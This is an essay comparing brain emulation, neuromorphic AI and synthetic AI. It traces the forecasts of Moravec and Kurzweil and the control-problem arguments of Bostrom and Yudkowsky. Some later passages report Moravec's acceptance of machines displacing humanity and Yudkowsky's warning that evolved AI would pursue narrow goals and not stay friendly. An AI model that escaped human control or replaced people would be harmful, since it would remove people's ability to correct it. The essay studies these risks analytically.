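# Brain-inspired versus synthetic AI: which route was judged more dangerous, and why

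## Three routes to machine intelligence: emulating, imitating or designing

Human-level machine intelligence usually means a computer system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In the years before 2015, writers on the risks of such systems distinguished three ways of building one. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means scanning a particular person's brain and running a close model of it as software. Neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, AI borrows some features of the brain's organisation without reproducing anybody's mind. Synthetic AI, which some authors call "de novo AI", is designed without imitating the brain at all.

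These writers disagreed over which route to prefer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain as a guide or benchmark for AI, while the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain-inspired AI was the least safe of the three in expectation. The dispute stems from the control problem, which is how to make sure that an AI more capable than its makers does what they intend. A solution could rely on the builders' understanding of the machine or on motives it shares with people, and the three routes differ in how much of each they provide.

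### One memory system, built three ways

Suppose a team wants a machine that remembers events, such as who came to a meeting and what they agreed, and recalls them when they matter.

A team that chooses emulation starts with one preserved human brain. It scans the brain in great detail and combines the scan with models of how each kind of nerve cell responds to signals. The team does not have to know how a brain stores a memory, which Bostrom (p. 238) listed among the questions neuroscience had yet to answer. If the copy is accurate enough, the machine remembers events the way the donor did and starts with the donor's own memories.

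A neuromorphic team starts from published neuroscience. For example, many neuroscientists think that the hippocampus takes in new events quickly and that the cortex absorbs them more slowly, helped by some replay during sleep. Engineers could write a program with a fast store, a slow store and a nightly replay from one to the other. They would have to understand this arrangement well enough to code it, but they might copy some details without knowing what they contribute. The finished system would organize memory roughly as the brain does, but it wouldn't contain any particular person's memories. Bostrom (p. 237) similarly defined neuromorphic AI as AI that mimics "some aspects of cortical organization" without the fidelity of a proper emulation. In a later article for The Conversation, he guessed that perhaps only a few basic principles of the brain remained to be found before somebody could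 build such a system.

A synthetic team starts from the task, asking how many events the machine must store, how fast it must find one, and what it should discard when it runs out of room. The engineers choose a data structure that meets these demands and work out how it will perform. They have no working example to follow, so they must supply whatever theory the design needs. The result may resemble a library catalogue more than human memory.

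A team could generate thousands of candidate programs at random, keep the ones that remember best, vary those and repeat. This procedure, a genetic algorithm, copies no brain, so its products count as synthetic by the definition above, but the team may have little idea why the winning program works. In The Conversation, Bostrom treated such brute-force methods as a separate path from the mathematical, first-principles approach. The three-way scheme conflates how much a machine resembles a brain with how well its builders understand it, though the two can vary independently. The *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, an online discussion of the types of digital intelligence, instead distinguishes programs by how well they are understood. Programmers write the code of a "transparent AI" explicitly and largely understand it, whereas an "opaque AI" may be a jumble of modules from different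 teams. Whole brain emulation is a further type.

### Scan, translate, simulate

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that emulating a brain does not require a complete science of the mind. They divided the work into three capabilities.

The first step is scanning. Technicians preserve a brain, for instance by turning the tissue into a kind of glass, then cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the workshop consensus was that a scan would have to resolve blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The second step is translation. Software follows each fibre from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), sorts the cells into types and estimates how strongly each cell affects its neighbours.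 It then assigns each cell a mathematical model of the right type. The last step is simulation, in which a powerful computer runs all the models together, connected to a virtual or robotic body.

Sandberg and Bostrom gave "emulation" a stricter meaning than "simulation". Describe the original system by a state x, which changes under inputs I according to a rule f and produces outputs O according to a rule g:

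x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the original if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if it also changes state by the same rule f, allowing for relabelled states, so that its outputs match because its inner workings do. Brains do not quite fit this definition because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and a tiny error at the start can grow until the copy's moment-to-moment behaviour has nothing in common with the original's. The roadmap therefore suggests a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. A successful emulation would act as the donor might have acted, but nobody could use it to predict what the donor would have said on a particular occasion.

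To emulate a brain, researchers need a database of its components and the local rules by which each one changes from moment to moment, but they don't need a theory of thought. If memories form when synapses strengthen and weaken, a correct model of synapses will form memories even if no one in the laboratory can explain how. Bostrom (p. 30) concluded that emulation requires much better technology but no fundamental theoretical breakthrough.

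Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged limits to this claim. Builders need some understanding of function to decide which data to collect and to check whether a model is behaving properly. They need more if their scans are poor or their computers slow, because they must then simplify the model, and doing that safely requires knowing which details matter. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants settled on the levels between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells.

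Faithful brain emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. They assume that somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a level below which the details do not affect behaviour, much as a computer's logic does not depend on the path of each electron. A turbulent fluid has no such level because small eddies can change large ones. If the brain were like that, faithful emulation would be infeasible, though partial models of particular regions might still be useful.

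Emulating a brain takes more than a map of the connections among its neurons, called a connectome. Researchers had mapped the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, by the mid-1980s. Yet in 2014 Bostrom (pp. 34–35) wrote that nobody had emulated any brain, including the worm's, because the map did not record which synapses excite and which inhibit, or how strongly. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) found that models built on the worm's connectome reproduced specific behaviours, but that no method could yet record individual spikes from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species.

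### Where imitation ends and emulation begins

The three routes are best pictured as parts of one scale, with designs that owe nothing to the brain at one end and a copy of an entire brain at the other. Some systems in between borrow only a general principle from the brain. Bostrom (p. 28) gives three examples: artificial neural networks, the layered processing of perception, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward. Detailed models of particular circuits, including what Sandberg and Bostrom call partial brain emulations, are closer to a full copy. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a continuum between inferring useful principles from brains and copying them in detail, and said that growing knowledge of the brain could be useful at many points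 along it.

Saying that one part of the continuum is more dangerous than another requires a dividing line. In note 12 to chapter 14, Bostrom tentatively proposed counting a system as an emulation if it reproduces either the values or the full range of cognitive and evaluative tendencies of a human being, whether particular or generic. He chose this criterion because it would plausibly matter to the control problem, and he added that meeting it might require rather high fidelity.

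The test therefore depends only on the resulting system, however it was built. Earlier in the book (p. 33), Bostrom described three grades of success in emulation. A high-fidelity emulation keeps the donor's knowledge, skills and values. A generic one resembles an infant, with no adult memories but a normal human capacity to learn. A distorted one can do most of the donor's intellectual work, but some of its dispositions are significantly non-human. By the test in the note, a distorted emulation could count as neuromorphic even though it came from a complete scan of a person's brain. This case matters because, in The Conversation, Bostrom expected a cruder technique yielding a "distorted human-ish mind" to arrive before a perfect one.

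Bostrom did not claim to know which part of the scale would produce human-level intelligence first. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible and prompted people to attempt it, but the first working aeroplanes did not flap their wings. People first mastered fire, by contrast, by copying fires that occurred naturally (pp. 28–29). Bostrom thought the brain likewise shows that intelligence is possible, but not whether the best way to build it is to copy the brain or to find another mechanism. He also allowed that a few techniques from the brain and a few purely artificial ones could together produce human-level intelligence, in a machine that need not resemble a brain.

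People used fire long before anyone could explain combustion. If intelligence is like fire, somebody may create it without being able to explain how it works.

### Other uses of the word

Authors did not all mean the same thing by "neuromorphic". *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented The Uncertain Future, a web application that produced a forecast for AI from users' beliefs about subjects such as computing power, brain modelling and nuclear war. Its developers worked at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. The application's *Frequently Asked Questions* defined neuromorphic AI as a software model of the human brain detailed enough to duplicate general intelligence. Programmers "would simply copy features of human neurobiology and simulate them in a computer", which is close to emulation. All other AI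 was "non-neuromorphic" and guided by a theory of intelligence. The developers expected most projects to commit to one philosophy or the other. However, the notes accompanying the application's code list neuromorphic computing and whole brain emulation as separate items.

The definition in *Neuromorphic AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, falls somewhere between the other two. It requires that "most of the functionality" come from the human brain, while Bostrom requires only "some aspects". Anyone who applies the Uncertain Future's definition to *Superintelligence* will mistake a warning about partial copies of the brain for a warning about uploads.

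Neuromorphic hardware is a separate matter. Los Alamos National Laboratory uses "neuromorphic computing" to refer to physical devices, specifically energy-efficient electrical and photonic networks modelled on biological ones. In principle, an engineer could run a brain-inspired program on an ordinary processor, or a program not inspired by the brain on a neuromorphic chip. The safety arguments are mainly about the design of the mind rather than the chip.

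### What experts expected

In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) put almost exactly this three-way choice to people at a conference on machine intelligence. They asked how similar the first human-level system would be to the human brain, and explained that a "completely artificial" system would resemble the brain as a plane resembles a bird. Of 32 answers, 8 favoured something extremely close to biology, 12 something substantially inspired by it and 12 something wholly artificial. This is not statistically distinguishable from an even split, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with great caution because the poll was informal and the group self-selected.

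A larger survey followed in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. Replies came from 170 of 549 people, in four groups:

| Group | Replies |
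|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 |
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 |

Overall, 29 percent of respondents chose whole brain emulation, but the share was 46 percent among those who had attended the conferences on general AI and 0 percent among the most-cited authors.

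The gap between none of 29 and roughly 33 of 72 is too wide to put down to chance, even in samples this small. Differences between the respondents probably explain much of it. The conferences on general AI took place in Oxford, with Müller and Bostrom as organisers or hosts, and drew people already committed to building general intelligence. The most-cited authors were older and worked mostly on technical problems. The question was about contributions, and one person could tick both emulation and neural networks, so the 46 percent is not a forecast that emulation would come first. Of all respondents, 42 percent chose the option nearest to neuromorphic AI, "algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience", which put it level with integrated cognitive architectures and behind only cognitive science. The four groups did not differ significantly on that option.

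## Kurzweil and Moravec: the brain as guide and yardstick

Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of speech-recognition systems, both forecast human-level machines within a few decades, using numbers taken from the brain. Moravec used the brain to estimate how fast a computer would have to be, but expected engineers to find the programs mostly by building robots and improving them. Only Kurzweil bet on brain-inspired AI, expecting to find the programs in the brain itself.

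### From a retina to a whole brain

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, blamed the slow progress of AI on its computers, which he estimated were about a million times too weak. He first compared them with human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one simple operation, such as finding edges, and the eye handles about ten images a second. The visual system therefore performs some 10,000 operations on a full image every second. The PDP-10, a common computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to perform one, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. A cruder method, which treated each of the brain's neurons as a switch that can flip a thousand times a second, also gave a factor of about a million. Moravec thought a million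 dollars would buy enough computing to close the gap in ten years.

He later based the estimate on the retina alone, because it was the best understood major part of the human nervous system and because robot vision programs did similar work. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an adaptation of his book *Mind Children*, gave the calculation. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve. Each one reports a spot, a line or some movement in a patch of the image, and the retina renews it about ten times a second. A vision program needs at least 100 computer instructions to produce one such result. Matching the retina therefore takes

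1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

which was about the speed of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer.

The right way to scale the retina estimate up to the whole brain was less obvious. The retina has about a thousandth of the brain's neurons but only a hundred-thousandth of its volume, because retinal cells are unusually small. Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000 and arrived at 10¹³ instructions per second. Computing power per dollar had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach this speed around 2010 and a personal computer around 2030.

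In the 1990s Moravec dropped the compromise and scaled by size alone. This gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), as he explained in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), an online extract from his book *Robot*. In his 1998 paper on when computer hardware would match the human brain, he predicted cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. Scaling by neuron count and scaling by volume give answers a hundredfold apart, but at the growth rate Moravec used in 1989, that difference shifts the forecast by only about thirteen years.

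Two other assumptions matter more. Moravec assumed that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, which he called "a risky extrapolation". He also assumed that somebody would write programs for the rest of the brain as efficient as the vision programs were for the retina. His figure allows only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. It is the computing power needed by programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons without simulating each cell, and nobody had such programs for most of the brain. At best, then, the calculation gives the date after which inadequate hardware is no longer what holds AI researchers back.

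Moravec looked to chess for an independent check on his retina estimate. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In his summary of the same chapter (1998), Moravec rated Deep Blue's special-purpose chips at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and counted the result as support for the retina estimate. The support is weak, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

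Moravec had better evidence that hardware had limited progress in AI. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers moved to cheaper and cheaper computers, so the power available to a single program stayed near one million instructions per second, which he considered roughly equal to an insect's. Then it began to rise, and within a few years computers were reading text, recognizing speech and steering cars across the country. The timing fits his account, although the programs had also improved over those decades.

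*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" (1976)*, a note in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, was an early rejection of Moravec's conclusion. It argued that even a billion times the computing power of the time might not be enough with the ideas then current, and that the computers of the time might be enough if somebody programmed them well enough. Moravec answered the second point in *Ripples and Puddles*. He allowed that existing hardware might be enough for reasoning but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes every second. He never had as good an answer to the first. He thought the ideas would come because evolution had produced intelligence without any.

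### Retracing the evolution of minds

In the 1976 essay, Moravec pointed out that intelligence had evolved more than once. An octopus in a Jacques Cousteau film works out how to uncork a bowl with a lobster inside, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and people was something like a hydra, with only a primitive net of nerves. Crows solve problems with parts of the brain that mammals do not have. If undirected evolution had produced intelligence several times, Moravec argued, engineers should have "great confidence" that they could do the same "in short order". He compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible. People flew once they had powerful enough engines, and they refined the aerodynamics afterwards. He mocked colleagues who wanted the laws of intelligence first, asking where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had begun by looking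 for universal laws of rocket construction. Eliezer Yudkowsky later objected to this readiness to build without a theory.

Researchers had tried to imitate nervous systems with neural networks and conscious reasoning with logic programs. Moravec thought either approach could eventually succeed, but in *The Universal Robot* (1991) he called the direct imitation of nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining a working brain in detail is tedious. Logic programs reasoned well only about very narrow subjects, so a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. In an exchange with critics hosted online by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he said the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of thought, when most of human intelligence lies beneath it.

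Moravec preferred to build robots that had to see and move, and to add abilities in roughly the order in which animals had acquired them. *The Universal Robot* describes four generations of robots, a decade apart. The first generation, from about 2000 to 2010, would follow fixed programs, so a robot that hit its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef would keep hitting it. Second-generation robots would have several ways of doing each step, and signals resembling pain and pleasure would change how often they used each one. The robot that kept hitting its elbow would gradually learn to chop with its other hand. Third-generation robots, from 2020 to 2030, would rehearse the meal many times in an internal simulation before cooking it. The fourth generation would combine this simulator with the reasoning programs that the conventional AI industry had been perfecting in the meantime, giving robots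 most of the abilities of a human being.

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, claimed that this path needs no great theories or insights, "helpful though they can be". He matched past robots to animals: a light-seeking machine of 1950 to bacteria, a cart that took five hours to cross 30 metres in 1980 to a slug, and his own laboratory's robots of 2000 to a guppy. He also compared the memory of large computers with neuron counts in the largest nervous systems, and found that computers had advanced about as far in each decade as animals had in a hundred million years. By this count, engineers were re-evolving the mind ten million times faster than nature had. But this comparison covers only size, and a computer with as many bits of memory as an animal has neurons can't necessarily do what the animal does.

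Moravec used the brain for a measurement and the history of animals as a guide to the order in which to build a robot's abilities. He allowed engineers to look at neurons for hints, which he likened to peeking at the answers in the back of the book, but his plan did not require anyone to discover how the brain works. In terms of the three routes, his robot's mind would be mostly synthetic, with some borrowing from animal learning.

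Bostrom (p. 24) quoted the 1976 argument and denied that it could justify "great confidence". He wrote that engineers have matched evolution at flight and sonar but lag far behind it in growing a body from an embryo, self-repair and immune defence. Evolution's success puts an upper limit on how hard it is to design intelligence, but that limit could lie far above what people can do. He then considered copying evolution by brute force (pp. 24–27). Simulating the nervous systems of a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, and he judged that even another century of growth in computing power at the historical rate would not be enough. There is also a selection effect, because intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it fails on nearly every other.

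The first reply succeeds against Moravec, because one favourable analogy cannot show which kind of problem intelligence is. The second mostly does not apply to him, because he wanted engineers to design each stage, not rerun natural selection. His examples of octopuses and crows weaken the third. People would exist to ask about evolution whether or not octopuses could open bowls, so the cleverness of octopuses is evidence that evolution can produce that level of intelligence fairly easily. But it is not evidence of how hard it is to get from there to human intelligence, which has evolved on Earth only once.

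### Kurzweil's plan to reverse-engineer the brain

Kurzweil also began with trends. In *THE SINGULARITY*, a talk for the website Edge, he explained that he took up forecasting as an inventor, after noticing that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) applies forecasting to the brain. He argued that computing power alone would not produce human-level AI, and that the best place to look for the missing software was the human brain, the only working example.

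Under the plan, neuroscientists scan the brain one region at a time and catalogue each region's types of neuron and their connections. Modellers use the data to build a simulation and compare its performance with that of living tissue. Once they understand what the region computes, they replace the detailed simulation with a simpler program that does the same job, improve it, and run it on hardware far faster than neurons. Kurzweil's main example was a model of the auditory system by the researcher Lloyd Watts, which ran in real time and could locate and identify sounds. He thought such simplification would work generally because a brain region is often simpler to describe than its cells, just as a programmer can describe a computer without mentioning the physics of its transistors.

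Kurzweil called these programs "neuromorphic", and they are also neuromorphic AI in Bostrom's sense. Kurzweil distinguished this goal from uploading and made a separate estimate for each.

Kurzweil estimated the computation needed for functional simulation, which reproduces human abilities but not a particular person, by scaling up from several brain regions. Moravec's estimate for the retina scaled up to about 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole brain. Watts estimated that human-level sound localization takes 10¹¹ calculations a second, and the cortex responsible for it contains at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10⁴ per neuron, so the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵. Kurzweil rounded up to 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

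Kurzweil thought engineers might have to model every connection in the brain to upload a person. He estimated 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Each connection can act about 200 times a second, which makes roughly 10¹⁶ events per second. Each event takes about 1,000 calculations to model, so the total is about 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

| | Functional simulation | Uploading a person |
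|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
| Memory, in bits | 10¹³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Enough hardware for $1,000 | around 2020 | early 2030s |
| Working result | 2029 | end of the 2030s |

Kurzweil expected brain-inspired AI about ten years before the first upload, and not only because of the cost of computers. He wrote that someone could in theory upload a brain without understanding its overall plan, but that this was unlikely to work in practice. Engineers would have to know which molecular details matter and which are noise, and they could confirm this only by first building a working functional simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom play down the need for such understanding in their roadmap, though they do not deny it. If Kurzweil was right, uploading in practice requires developing brain-inspired AI first.

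Kurzweil's timetable depended on how fast neuroscience would progress. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year, and he inferred that understanding would keep pace. *AI Impacts' Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by a project that studies AI forecasts, points out that Kurzweil argued the software would develop fast but never measured its progress in years or compared it with that of the hardware, so it is unclear why the two should arrive together. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that understanding a complex system gets harder as researchers go deeper, because each discovery reveals more that needs explaining. Sharper images of synapses do not by themselves show what the synapses do. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* criticizes Kurzweil for choosing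 technologies that had grown exponentially and leaving out the many that had not.

### How much a genome says about a brain

Kurzweil had a second argument that the brain's design is within reach. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetitive, and he estimated that it compresses to 30 to 100 million bytes, less than the program for Microsoft Word. Slightly more than half of that describes the brain. The genes specify the basic wiring of the cerebellum only once, for instance, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times. An adult brain contains about a billion times as much information as the genome, but it acquires the rest by learning. Engineers would therefore need to find only the compact initial design and could let the machine learn everything else.

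A press report of a 2010 talk, quoted in MetaFilter's *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010), put the brain's share at 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil described what some of that code would do. The book describes the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles most perception and thought, as some 300 million copies of one basic unit, a pattern recognizer of about 100 neurons. Low-level recognizers detect the strokes of a letter, higher ones detect letters and then words, and each level sends predictions to the one below.

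The biologist P. Z. Myers replied to the 2010 talk that the genome does not contain a design for the brain in any such sense. It specifies proteins, and a brain results from their interactions with one another, with other cells and with the outside world over years of growth. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) clarified the dispute. Both men agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer the brain by reading the genome, and Kurzweil said he had never claimed otherwise. But he still held that the size of the genome shows how complex the brain's design can be.

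Kurzweil was partly right, because the genome cannot contribute more information to the brain than it contains. But such a short description is enough only because a living embryo interprets it, with all the chemistry that folds proteins and steers growing nerve fibres. Kurzweil counted the extra information in the cell's machinery and thought it too small to matter. He did not count the laws of chemistry, which already operate in the embryo but which a programmer would have to simulate or find a way around. A short program can also be hard to find. One line of algebra generates the endlessly detailed Mandelbrot set, but hardly anyone shown only the picture could work out the formula. The genome argument gives some reason to think that a compact learning system exists, but very little indication of how long people will take to discover one.

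Moravec drew a more modest conclusion from the same mismatch. He wrote in *Robot* that a few billion bits of genome cannot specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so the brain must begin as a regular structure that learning then shapes. He took this as a reason for robots to learn from examples, but did not use it to estimate how much code anyone would have to write.

### What each of them said about danger

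In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil described ways of containing self-replicating machines but conceded that none would contain an intelligent adversary. "Inherently there will be no absolute protection against strong AI," he wrote. He cited Yudkowsky's work on keeping a self-improving AI friendly, but placed his hopes in an open market, where people accept or reject each small advance, and in a merger between people and machines. He argued that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us," since it would be embedded in human bodies and brains.

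Kurzweil's argument depends on who is joined to the AI, not on the idea that a machine built on the brain's principles will inherit human values, so it would apply equally to a synthetic AI that people wired into their heads. It also depends on timing. He expected machines to pass for human by 2029 but the artificial part of human thought to predominate only in the 2030s, and he held that a machine at the human level will "necessarily soar past it". By his own dates, powerful AI would exist for some years before it was part of anyone. Even a completed merger would give AI the values of whoever had merged with it, and those people might be malicious. Kurzweil himself wrote at length about terrorists with engineered viruses. In a later book, quoted in the *Human Life Review*, he still expected that "we will merge with AI", through virtual neurons in the cloud.

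Kurzweil also answered a worry similar to Bostrom's later one. W. French Anderson, a pioneer of gene therapy, had compared people who alter human biology to a boy who can take a watch apart and put it back together. If the boy tries to improve the watch, he will probably ruin it, because he does not understand the calculations behind the strength of each spring. Kurzweil replied that tens of thousands of scientists were testing their models at every stage and would not rebuild the brain without detailed analysis. His reply fits careful research programmes, but it does not explain why a company in a hurry would wait for the analysis once a half-understood model started to work.

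Moravec expected machines to replace humanity and did not much mind. In a passage from *Mind Children*, quoted in Organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, he pictures a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In 2000 he wrote that robots would take over every essential role and could then "displace us from existence". He was less alarmed than others because he regarded the machines as children, "ourselves in more potent form", to whom people should give every advantage before bowing out. He thought people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement by creating "tame" superintelligences to look after them, though only "for a while" and with careful maintenance, and that the future belonged to the "wild" ones. Anyone unwilling to be left behind could have a robot surgeon replace their brain with software, layer by layer.

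Moravec did think about how to make robots behave. He suggested giving a household robot a model of its owner's feelings and a module that sent a trouble signal whenever the model showed distress, which would train the robot to be kind. In 1991 he described intelligent machines as sharing human goals and being shaped by human values. But he accepted the outcome whether or not any of this worked, since he was content for the future to go to machines that nobody could constrain. Someone who wants AI to do what its makers intend can learn little from Moravec about which route is safer, because he saw success in many outcomes they would consider failures.

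### The forecasts in 2026

Moravec's first date was badly wrong. By his own later arithmetic, the fastest supercomputer ten years after the 1976 essay was still 10,000 times slower than a brain. His retina-based dates were much more accurate. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, and supercomputers passed his original 10¹³ mark well before 2010. His higher figure was 10¹⁴. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in January 2025, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations a second, and up to 1.8 × 10¹⁵ of the very low-precision operations that suit neural networks. Instructions and arithmetic operations are not quite the same unit, but the forecast of cheap machines at about that speed in the 2020s was close.

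Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected $1,000 to buy the same speed by around 2020. That was too optimistic, as the 2025 card still falls short by a factor of about 180 in ordinary arithmetic and about 6 in low-precision arithmetic. By his own reasoning such errors hardly matter, since he calculated that even a thousandfold error about the brain would delay his forecasts by only eight years.

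The neuroscience is much further behind. Kurzweil expected billions of microscopic robots to be scanning living brains from inside the capillaries during the 2020s, but no such robots exist. Nobody has reverse-engineered the neocortex, though some companies were still looking for its algorithm in 2026. Yet his forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, on which he has a public bet, looks far more likely to come true than it did in 2005. Large language models already hold conversations that many people cannot tell from a human's. Their makers trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text without waiting for region-by-region models of the brain, so the forecast may come true on time by a different method from the one Kurzweil expected.

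Moravec's record on method is mixed too. In *Robot* he predicted that powerful computers at the factory would process large training sets under human supervision and distil the results into settings, which makers would copy into huge numbers of smaller machines. Companies now train and distribute AI models in much this way. However, he got the order of events wrong. In 2000 he expected robots to be able to do almost any simple chore by about 2010, but such machines were only beginning to reach homes and factories in 2026. He also thought that reasoning programs would lack common sense until robots had gathered it for them by moving about in the world, whereas language models picked up a great deal of it from text.

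The merger of humans with AI, which was supposed to make AI safe, has made the least progress. Kurzweil predicted that people would begin to extend their brains with nanobots in the 2020s. In 2026, brain implants were medical devices for a small number of patients, and capable AI was running in data centres.

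## Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute: understand before building

Moravec wanted engineers to build thinking machines first and work out the theory later, as the rocket pioneers had done with rockets. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, thought this approach reckless for AI. Engineers can learn from a rocket that explodes, but they may not get a second attempt with a machine far more capable than they are. He concluded that people should build such a machine only from principles they understand well enough to predict what it will try to do.

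Yudkowsky argued that imitating the brain without a theory of intelligence is a poor way to build an intelligent machine, and that anyone who succeeded this way would have no grounds for trusting the result. Either claim could be true without the other. If imitation works well, the safety worry becomes more pressing, because machines that nobody understands will arrive sooner.

### Friendly AI in 2001

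In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people, does not harm them, and stays this way however far it advances. His AI would treat its current goals as hypotheses about what people mean by friendliness, rather than as a final list of rules from its programmers, and would treat the programmers' statements as evidence. This would give it a reason to let them fix their mistakes. But it might not recover from an error that disabled its error-correction machinery, which he called a "catastrophic failure of Friendliness".

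The paper argues that faster computers let less insightful researchers build AI, because they can replace understanding with brute search. But making the AI friendly depends on architecture and "depth of understanding", which faster chips do not provide. As computers improve, the insight needed to build AI therefore falls, eventually well below the insight needed to make it safe. Copying parts of the brain could widen the gap in the same way, because evolution has already done the design work. Engineers would need less insight to build AI but just as much to make it safe.

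In 2001, Yudkowsky worried most about using evolution to build AI. If researchers used a genetic algorithm to improve a simple AI, keeping the versions that played chess best, the procedure would preserve only what helped to win games. Whatever goals the AI began with would collapse into the simplest one that works, "Win at chess", and it would lose any sense of when winning does not matter, since no game tests for that. He guessed that with around 10²⁵ operations a second this might produce a superintelligence, but it "would probably not be Friendly". He could think of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe.

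Yudkowsky was less hostile to the brain as a model. He mocked projects for superficial resemblance to it, such as those that advertised "the same parallel neural architecture as the human brain" but had the architecture of an earthworm's brain, or neurons too simplified to compete even with an earthworm. In the paper's glossary he spoke well of "organic" systems, including biological neural networks, because they tolerate errors that would break a more brittle program. He also listed "self-opaque neural nets" among the assumptions that would make the safety problem easier, but advised designers not to count on this. An AI that cannot read its own workings cannot readily rewrite its goals.

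Yudkowsky also considered whether an uploaded human would be a safer first superintelligence. He said that ideally a Friendly AI would be so plainly more trustworthy than any person that people would choose it to go first even if they had a working uploading machine. The AI would have to make the right decisions with half its brain shut down, with false information and with bugs that its makers had planted. He thought they should normally hold back a less trustworthy AI, unless the delay carried a greater risk of some other catastrophe. He was comparing uploads with a Friendly AI that nobody knew how to build, so the comparison gives little evidence of which route was safer in practice.

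### Bridges, chips and tanks

Yudkowsky (2006) gave the argument its best-known form in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter drafted for a book published in 2008. He began with a result from the theory of computation that no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program does, or even whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Yet engineers make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. In the same way, a civil engineer can design a bridge and show that it will hold at least 30 tons without knowing how every possible structure behaves, or the exact load at which that bridge will fail.

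This partly answers the objection that nobody can predict a mind cleverer than their own. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), the Singularity Institute's overview of its work, used Deep Blue as the example. Inspecting the chess computer could not have shown that it would beat Kasparov, but it could have shown that the computer was searching for winning positions rather than losing ones. Builders who understand a design may be able to guarantee its goal without foreseeing how it will pursue that goal.

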